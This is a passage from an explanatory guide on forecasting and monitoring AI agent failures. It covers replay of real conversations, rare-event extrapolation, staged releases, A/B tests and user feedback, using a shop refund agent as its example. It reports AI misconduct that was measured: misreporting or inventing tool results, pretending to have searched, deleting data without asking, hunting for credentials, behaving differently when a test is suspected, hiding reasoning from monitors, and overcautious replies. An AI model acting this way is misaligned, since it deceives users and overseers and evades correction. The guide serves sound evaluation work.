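Tests with simulated customers and past failures can show the shop how its agent fails, but not how often it will fail with real customers, because the team chose the test cases for being hard. An agent that gives a forbidden refund in 5% of hard cases might do so with one ordinary customer in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests consist of real messages that earlier models handled badly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares failure rates on these tests with rates in ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 broke the rule on hateful content in 5.7% of the test cases but in 39 of every 100,000 real replies, a ratio of about 150 to one. For sexual content the ratio was about 60 to one, so no single factor converts a test score into a rate in real traffic.

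The failure rate on hard prompts can even move in the opposite direction from the rate in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate for violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on hard prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 in real use.

### How Deployment Simulation works

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which replays real conversations to predict these rates. For the shop, it would work like this:

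1. The team picks customer messages at random from recent conversations with the current agent. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The new agent writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to live use.
3. A model searches these replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, writes a grader for each kind, and then stops editing the graders.
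5. The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast for that failure.
6. After release, the team runs the same graders on the new agent's real conversations and compares the rates with the forecasts.

Because the sample is random, common requests appear often and unusual ones rarely, as they do in live use. The sample also contains requests that nobody would have thought to write a test for.

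Williams and colleagues tried the method on releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. An LLM judge labelled the last reply in each conversation.

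The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the release, then improved their software and registered new ones on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the final forecasts were still blind.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In 13 comparisons, the real rate of some type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment Simulation gave the right direction of change in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six errors were ties, because no model failed any of the prompts about extremism. The simulation was right in all five comparisons where the two methods differed. If the methods were equally good, all five differences would favor the same method about 6% of the time, so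 the result is encouraging but rests on few cases.

OpenAI reports that Deployment Simulation's forecasts of the rates had a median error of 1.5-fold. An error of that size would turn a true rate of 10 per 100,000 into a forecast of 15 or 6.7. A team could also forecast by assuming that each rate will stay the same as in the previous release. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was closer to the true rate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and on the preregistered measure it was no better on average (*p* = 0.66).

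Some of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
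| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than last release's rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and for 3 of the other 9. The 8 of 11 result is less impressive than it looks, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least 1.5-fold for every behaviour in that group. The team also can't know before release which behaviours will be in that group.

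The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The rate was forecast to fall sixfold but instead tripled, ending up 21 times higher than predicted.

Calculator hacking is also the only new kind of failure the method has found. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, their automatic search found it. It was fairly common by then, so this is little evidence of whether the search can find rarer failures. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The researchers take this as evidence that no new kind of misconduct occurred more than about three times in 100,000, but they assume that the search detects anything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

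Comparing the forecast with real use can also mislead, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the later measurement. If a grader misses half of all failures, both rates will be half their true values, and the forecast will look accurate.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the live product, or because customers' requests have changed. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The model and the requests were the same as in live use, so any difference in the failure rate came from the environment. They also compared those replays with GPT-5.4's replays of GPT-5.2's conversations, which differed only in the requests.

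The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

The shop should run the same check before it tests a new agent. If its current agent gives forbidden refunds in 1% of real conversations but 3% of replays, the replay set-up needs fixing. Even after fixing it, the shop should compare the new agent's replays with the current agent's, because an error that affects both equally cancels out.

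For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed real traffic with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%, and judged that this did not materially change the model's risk. A score on hard prompts could not support that judgement, because it doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI tested each behaviour at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the changes it reports are probably due to chance.

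In the same document, the median error caused by the environment was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for misconduct. But OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software too much since making them. A team that wants to check its forecasts has to keep the old version of the software running until it has measured the real rates.

Changes in traffic caused smaller errors that still matter. Failure rates for a single ChatGPT model varied from week to week, and for the typical behaviour this variation was larger than the change between releases. Edits to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations. For the shop, openings from early December would be a poor guide to January, when people return Christmas presents.

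### Replaying conversations that use tools

When the shop's new agent replays a refund request, it must not pay a real customer. The order has also changed since the original conversation. If the old agent refunded the kettle, today's database contains that refund, and the new agent would correctly refuse to pay again.

OpenAI faced a harder version of this problem with coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in a session. Williams and colleagues had another LLM invent the tool results, and gave it four aids:

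- the original session, so that an identical call could get the identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model had to pick the real ending of a session over a simulated one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so a new judge might do better. In OpenAI's two later system cards, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was about 42%.

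The shop has only a few tools, so it can let the agent use the real tool code instead of having an LLM imitate the tools. The code runs on a copy of the database, restored to its state when the customer wrote. The shop should also replay recorded errors. If the payment service timed out in the original conversation, it should time out again, because the double refund happens only after a timeout. The recording is less useful when the new agent does something the old one didn't, because there is no recorded result to return.

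OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a comparison in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a split that uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand. Astra was still flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, a regression that the totals don't show.

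Part of the overall improvement may come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misconduct than Sol's. The monitor judged misconduct by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. People could check this by reviewing only the model's actions in a sample of unflagged sessions from each model.

### Models that recognise a test

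A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will get a score that is too good. Replay reduces this problem because the messages come from real people. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about how somebody would grade or monitor it:

| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
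|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Six groups of conventional tests | 98.9–100% | 0.8–76% |

The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The shop's simulated conversations probably contain similar ones. If every test customer is called John Smith and every order number starts with 1000, the agent may treat these customers differently from real ones. The shop can look for such clues by giving a model a mix of real and simulated transcripts and asking it which are which and why.

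Models can still suspect a test during replay. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so the environment may not explain the whole difference. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

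A commenter on the forum post for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that models mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in both real use and replays. So an agent might also suspect a test when the shop makes its payment service time out in every trial.

### Public conversations as a substitute

A team without its own traffic can replay somebody else's. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publish their 2023 and 2024 chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had three newer models write new final replies. The estimated failure rates were off by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when using recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly showed which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time; guessing would be right 50%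 of the time.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. It found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to detect the changes a new release usually brings.

Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours related to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to be working in the background. WildChat has few conversations of that kind. About two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. Before its launch, the shop could use WildChat to check for abusive replies or invented facts, but it would learn almost nothing about refunds.

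Outside testers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misconduct rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the greatest loss for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know how sure the model was.

### Sampling more from risky conversations

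Replaying a random sample is a slow way to measure a rare failure, because in most of the replayed conversations nothing could go wrong. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a future improvement, in which a team replays more conversations from the slices where it expects failures, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose the shop has 100,000 stored openings from last month. In 2,000 of them, the harness had already replaced early messages with a summary, as in the coat example. The shop replays 1,000 of these 2,000 openings and 1,000 of the other 98,000.

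| Slice | Openings last month | Replayed | Forbidden refunds | Openings each replay represents | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History summarised | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| All others | 98,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 98 | 0 |

The unweighted rate is 50 in 2,000, or 2.5%, which is 25 times too high because half of the sample came from a slice that makes up 2% of the traffic. With the weights, the estimate is 100 forbidden refunds in 100,000 openings, or 0.1%. If the shop had replayed 2,000 randomly chosen openings, it would have expected two forbidden refunds and had a 14% chance of seeing none.

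If the other openings never lead to a forbidden refund, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.014 percentage points. A random sample would need about 53,000 replays to match that.

But the shop doesn't know that the other openings are safe. By the 3/*n* rule, no failures in 1,000 replays is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which would add about 290 forbidden refunds a month. A single failure in that slice would add 98 to the estimate, almost doubling it. To lower the upper limit from 290 to about 30, the shop would have to replay 10,000 of the other openings without a failure. That would bring the total to 11,000 replays, still about a fifth of 53,000.

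If the shop knows each slice's share of the traffic and samples at random within it, choosing slices based on a wrong guess about where the risk is makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. False alarms are a bigger problem because they inflate the estimate. A grader that wrongly flagged ten of the 1,000 ordinary replays would add 980 refunds that never happened to the monthly total, so someone should read every flagged transcript from that slice.

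### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Another method looks for requests that nearly cause a failure. A request that looks fine in a single run may still fail once in a thousand runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each request's probability of failure, examine how it rises among the riskiest ones, and extrapolate that pattern to a much larger number of requests.

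For the shop, the steps would be:

1. Run each of, say, 1,000 requests many times and estimate its probability of failure, *p*.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which increases with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line: log(share) = *aψ* + *b*, where *a* is negative.
4. To forecast the riskiest of *n* requests, set the share to 1/*n* and solve for the score.

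The result is

*ψₙ* = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

and the forecast probability is *pₙ* = exp(−exp(−*ψₙ*)). (The paper's version of the first formula has the wrong sign in front of *b*.)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives the reason to expect a straight line. The largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and for one of them, the Gumbel distribution, this plot is approximately straight at the top.

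Suppose that one request in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. A line through those two points implies that −log *p* shrinks by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then fail 4.6% of the time. Among 100,000 requests, the shop would expect some customer to send one that the agent gets wrong about 13% of the time, though it has seen none with a failure probability above 1%.

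The same curve can give the share of requests above a chosen danger level. Combined with the measured probabilities, it gives the chance that at least one of *n* requests fails, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). This chance can be high even if no single request is very risky.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the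 risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any replies. The shop can't do that for a forbidden refund, because an agent can issue one in many ways, so it would have to run each request repeatedly. In a smaller test that used repeated runs, with 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would fail more than half of its runs. Running 1,000 requests 100 times each takes 100,000 replies, though a team can avoid some of them by stopping early on requests that look safe.

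The method assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, which fails if an attacker adapts to the agent's replies. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve. With only ten points, a different sample of requests can give a noticeably different forecast. The researchers tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, so forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the tested range.

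It also helps only when some requests are riskier than others. The double refund depends on a timeout that can hit any customer, so there are no riskier requests to find. Forcing the timeout, as before, is a much better test.

### What replay misses

Replay covers one reply at a time. A reply can include several tool calls, so replay would catch an agent that makes three $80 refunds in one reply, but it could miss one that spreads them over three replies. The old agent's earlier replies may also make the new agent look better than it is, as in the experiments on switching models. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. Simulating more turns may add little for most ChatGPT failures, but a shop worried about drift still needs full simulated conversations.

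Privacy limits which conversations a team can use. OpenAI replayed only the chats of users who let it use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying information first. It left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, so its forecasts may not hold for those. The shop's agent needs a name and an order number to verify a customer, so the shop has to replace these with the same invented details in both the conversation and the copied database. Otherwise, the identity check will fail in every replay.

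Some failures are too rare for a sample of practical size to catch. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of one million would probably miss. Weighting the sample helps only if the team can guess which part of the traffic contains the failure.

Old conversations, like a regression set, don't cover features that didn't exist yet, such as gift cards. If the shop extends the return period to 45 days, its stored conversations will include customers who gave up after hearing that 41 days was too late, but none who argued about a return on day 46. Each replay also stops at the agent's reply, so it can't show whether the customer would have accepted the answer, complained or left.

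## Evidence from live users: experiments, monitoring and feedback

To learn how customers react to the new agent's replies, the shop has to let some customers use it. Any fault that the earlier tests missed will then affect those customers, so teams usually release a change in stages.

### From a shadow run to a full release

In a shadow run, the new agent receives the same live messages as the current one, but its replies go to a log instead of to customers. Like replay, a shadow run can test only one reply at a time, but it uses current requests, so the shop doesn't have to restore old orders.

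A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank starts new versions of its support agents on 1% to 5% of traffic while it watches error rates, satisfaction and handovers to staff. This catches common faults quickly. The shop makes 10,000 refunds a month, so a 1% release would handle about 100 of them. If an update made the agent fail a fifth of its refunds, there would be a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure within 14 refunds, or about four days. But a double refund that happens once in 5,000 refunds would have only a 2% chance of appearing in a month.

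An A/B test assigns users to the old or new version at random and runs long enough to measure the difference. Meta tests every update to the chat models in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) this way, typically for a week with 10% of traffic on each version. To detect a fall from 90% to 87% in the share of customers whose problem the agent solves, the shop needs about 1,770 customers per version. If every refund comes from a different customer, the test takes 11 days with half the customers on each version, or 53 days with 10% on each.

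Live tests find regressions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes an attempt to replace several code-suggestion models with one. An A/B test showed that an early version did worse on accepted suggestions, and the team trained the next version to fix this.

| Method | What it compares | Usual length | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Two versions' next replies to the same live messages | Hours or days | Nobody, if the new agent's tools can't change anything |
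| Canary release | Serious errors in the new version and the old one | Hours or days | The few users who get the new version |
| A/B test | Average results for two random groups of users | Days or weeks | Everyone in the group with the new version |
| Monitoring | This week's results and earlier weeks' | Permanent | All users |

Monitoring has no control group. If complaints about refunds rise in January, the cause may be a new prompt or customers returning Christmas presents.

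An agent that moves money needs more care at the start than one that only writes text. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a canary release as sufficient for an agent that summarises documents, but suggests a shadow run or human approval of each action for one that changes records. Going back to the old version doesn't recover money that the new one has paid out. The shop should write down in advance what will stop the release and who has the authority to stop it. If engineers repair the new agent during the canary release, the repaired agent is a new version and the count starts again.

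Rolling back can also fail if the team restores only part of the product. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends restoring the whole configuration, because a model may depend on a particular search index or data format. For example, the shop's old harness might be unable to read summaries that the new one stored.

### Assigning customers instead of messages

Each customer should keep the same version throughout an experiment. If the shop chose a version at random for every message, the two agents would continue each other's conversations, and one agent's mistakes could be attributed to the other. *PageLLM* (2025) describes a test on a shopping site that assigned versions by user ID for this reason. The test had more than 10 million users and found a statistically significant 0.44% rise in sales, but the 0.08% fall in failed sessions was not significant.

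The analysis should also use customers rather than messages as its unit, because results from the same customer tend to be similar. Suppose each customer sends 20 messages and the correlation between results from the same customer is 0.1. By the design-effect formula for clustered samples, 10,000 messages then give about as much information as 3,400 independent ones. The Copilot team avoids most of this problem by combining each user's results before comparing the groups.

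Running a test for longer helps less if the same people come back every day, because their results on different days are correlated. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) measured this correlation at Meta and included it in their calculations.

### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

People watching a live test want to stop it as soon as the result looks clear. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that developers at Netflix did this during canary releases, repeating statistical tests that are valid only when run once.

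*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated repeated checking in surveys with no real effect. It ran an ordinary test at the 5% level after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The test gave at least one false alarm in about 35% of the surveys, because each check gave random variation another chance to cross the threshold.

Sequential tests, like the one Li used to tell when a judge had changed, allow repeated checks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced p-values for A/B tests that people can monitor continuously. Such a test can be understood as a bet against the claim that the two versions are equal. The analyst starts with $1 and bets on each new result at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the analyst has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the betting lasts, so the test raises an alarm at $20.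 In the survey simulation, a test of this kind kept false alarms below 5%.

The drawback is that raising an alarm takes stronger evidence. Under the formula in the survey paper, a difference must reach about 3.0 standard errors at the planned sample size, compared with 1.96 for a test that runs once.

A team with a fixed deadline can do better by planning when to check its results. Perini and colleagues check once a day from day 5. They launch a change if the measured improvement is above an upper limit, abandon it if it is below a lower limit, and otherwise continue until day 17 at the latest. On about 2,000 real experiments, this averaged 8 days, 43% less than the standard 14. They accepted a false-alarm rate of 10%, twice the conventional level.

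The guarantee holds only if the team follows the rule. If a result falls below the lower limit and the team continues the test, the change has extra chances to pass by luck. Early stopping also exaggerates effects, since a test tends to stop early when chance has made the difference look large. The shop shouldn't expect a 6-point gain measured on day 5 to last.

For canary releases, Lindon and colleagues compare the whole distribution of results, because an average can hide serious harm. In their Netflix example, the average delay before a video starts may stay the same while a few viewers wait much longer. A new version of the shop's agent could likewise answer most customers slightly faster but leave a few waiting five minutes.

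Testing many metrics raises the same risk of false alarms as testing many slices, and the Copilot team reports p-values without adjusting for it.

### Metrics that reward the wrong behaviour

Suppose 700 of the shop's customers have easy problems and 300 have hard ones. The agent satisfies 90% of the easy group and 40% of the hard group, so its satisfaction rate is 75%. If a new version passes every hard case to staff, the agent's rate rises to 90%, although it serves nobody better. Gupta and colleagues warn about this trade-off and measure satisfaction alongside the self-service rate, which is the share of problems solved without staff.

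At Nubank, both measures usually rose. The bank's card-delivery agent gained 37 points on a score of whether customers would recommend the service, and 29 points on self-service. If the agent had simply handed off the hard cases, its self-service figure would have fallen. But the version it replaced could only search help pages and transfer customers, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of giving an agent tools than for the ability of A/B tests to detect small regressions.

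Across the versions of that agent that Nubank released, larger improvements in offline scores went with larger gains in customer satisfaction. This is encouraging for offline testing, but Nubank had used the same scores to drop weak versions before release, so the comparison can't show whether customers would have liked any of the dropped versions.

Engagement, the main measure in *CharacterFlywheel*, would be a poor measure for the shop because a customer who has to ask for a refund five times sends more messages than one who gets it immediately. Satisfaction can also mislead, because customers like receiving refunds that the policy forbids. OpenAI's A/B test of a GPT-4o update looked positive before the company withdrew the update for flattering users. The shop therefore needs its separate counts of forbidden refunds and wrongful refusals in live tests too.

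### Estimating a rare failure in live traffic

Teams can't read every conversation, so they often use a cheap model to pick out suspicious ones and a stronger model or a person to review those. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this with 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer product in *Who's in Charge?*. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations that looked irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, for example when the assistant confirmed a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

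In a validation test, the first model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the 0.076% figure probably misses some cases. Opus's grades were within one level of the human grade more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard for counting severe cases, because a grader could call moderate cases severe on the four-level scale and still meet it.

A team can estimate what its first stage misses by also reviewing a random sample of the conversations that the first stage didn't flag. Suppose the shop has collected a million conversations and a classifier flags 5,000 of them as possible policy violations. Staff review 500 of the flagged conversations and 2,000 of the others:

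| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Real violations found | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 1,000 | 830–1,170 |
| Not flagged | 995,000 | 2,000 | 1 | About 500 | 13–2,800 |

The best estimate is about 1,500 violations, but almost all the uncertainty comes from the single violation in the second group. The classifier may catch anywhere from 27% to 99% of violations. Even if none of the 2,000 had been violations, there could still be as many as about 1,500.

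To improve the estimate, staff should therefore read more of the unflagged conversations. Reviewing the other 4,500 flagged ones would remove an uncertainty of about 170. Reviewing 8,000 more unflagged ones would lower the upper limit from 2,800 to about 1,160, if violations appeared at the same rate. Two people should check every violation found in the unflagged group, because the weighting multiplies false alarms, as it does in replay.

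*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer version of this method used at Pinterest. The system gives posts with more views and higher risk scores a greater chance of being sampled, instead of dividing posts into flagged and unflagged. Every post has some chance of selection, and the system weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It has run daily for more than a year and alerts staff when the weekly change in prevalence is larger than the smallest change the sample can reliably detect.

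### OpenAI's tests on sensitive conversations

OpenAI had to measure rare events, long conversations and compliance with a written policy all at once when it changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. With the help of mental health experts, it wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, then updated the default model on October 3, 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these results:

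| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Automated score, previous GPT-5 and new GPT-5 | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Fall in failures implied by those scores | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
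| Estimated fall in undesired responses in live use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

The prevalence figures depend heavily on what OpenAI counts. The share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania is one-seventh the share of users with such signs. For suicide, OpenAI counts only explicit signs in the user figure but also includes implicit ones in the message figure. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low numbers substantially.

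Every comparison shows an improvement, but the comparisons differ on how large it is and which topic improved most. Responses about suicide improved least in the automated tests and most in the clinicians' assessment. One reason is that the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5.

The automated tests were also deliberately hard. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built them around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Tests built this way leave the next model a lot of room to improve.

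Disagreement among the clinicians may have made the improvement look smaller than it was. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time, about as often as two raters would if each independently misjudged 15% of responses. If the true share of undesired responses fell from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, such raters would report a fall from 43% to 22%, a 49% reduction.

The live estimates describe the traffic that matters most, but OpenAI reports no control group for them. The estimate for suicide also includes the effect of other safeguards that the company introduced around the same time. Together, the results are good evidence that the model improved, but they don't show by how much.

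The addendum also shows why a team should rerun its other tests after such a change. The extremism score fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, which may be chance, and the rate of invented answers on a set of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

OpenAI built another test set of long conversations in which failure was likely, and estimated that its latest models responded reliably in more than 95% of them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update in May to help ChatGPT recognize warning signs that build up gradually. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases about harming others. If the 50% is a relative increase, the earlier model responded safely at most 67% of the time. In that case, the May test must have been much harder than October's, so the two results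 don't show a trend.

Some risks show up only across separate conversations. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes about earlier safety concerns and uses them when they are relevant. In tests of GPT-5.5 Instant that spanned multiple conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an error in a note can affect a later conversation.

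OpenAI also checked whether the notes made ordinary chats worse, and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences. That check might not detect overcautious replies to unusual but harmless requests, such as a novelist's questions about a character's suicide.

### How users' reactions reveal new failures

Sometimes only the user's next message shows that a reply was wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows. The user ran it and complained that all the data had gone. A replay would have ended with the macro, before the complaint, and the macro could have looked reasonable.

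Sheahan used LLM judges to look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, check whether ChatGPT had caused this, and group the problems they found. This didn't require a list of failures in advance. One user had waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background, which it couldn't do.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's written rules for its models. Worsening mood can therefore help reviewers decide which conversations to check first, but it is a poor measure of quality. If 1% of all conversations contained a violation, about 98% of those with worsening mood would still contain none. Sheahan also stresses that mood isn't a goal for the model. An agent that aimed to keep customers happy could simply grant every refund.

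Other studies have found that users' messages are a useful but weak signal of dissatisfaction. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from these messages whether users would report being dissatisfied. In the English data, 17.8% of the labels were "dissatisfied", so random guessing would give an average precision of 17.8%. The best models reached up to about 33%.

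User feedback can also reveal faults that an LLM judge misses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had models revise them with and without simulated feedback. They selected the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error. When a strong model wrote the revisions, an LLM judge preferred the corrected answer only 55% of the time.

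### What complaints and ratings leave out

Few people rate replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that developers at Google rated 0.6% of their exchanges with a coding assistant, while about 8% of exchanges contained a message with positive or negative sentiment. For chat products, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1% to 3% of users giving ratings.

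The people who respond are also not typical. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulates dissatisfied users who are up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. Suppose 5% of the shop's conversations go badly, and 10% of the customers in those conversations leave a rating, compared with 1% of other customers. Then 34% of ratings are negative. If the shop makes the thumbs-down button easier to find and 20% of unhappy customers use it, the negative share rises to 51%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

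Anthropic points out that feedback is skewed towards severe problems and seldom explains what went wrong. Some of it doesn't concern a fault. In the real conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, a model classified only 48% of the critical feedback as applicable to every user with the same question. The rest included personal preferences, such as wanting a vegan recipe. A customer may also be right to complain that 30 days is too short for a return, even though the agent followed the policy.

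Users also approve of harmful replies when they don't recognise the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users had visibly acted on the advice and regretted it.

At Pinterest, the measured rate of policy violations was only weakly related to the number of confirmed user reports. The shop should therefore use complaints to find new kinds of failure and a random sample to estimate how often each kind occurs. Both methods are likely to miss double refunds, because a customer who receives $120 for a $60 kettle has little reason to complain and a random sample will rarely include such a case. Code that compares every refund with its order can find them.

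## Post-mortems of regressions that passed the tests

The shop can only write checks for failures it has thought of, such as double refunds. OpenAI and Anthropic run far larger suites than the shop's, and some regressions still get past them. Both companies have published post-mortems in which they explain what went wrong with a release and why the tests didn't stop it. Three incidents, one at OpenAI and two at Anthropic, involved seven separate faults.

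### GPT-4o, April 2025

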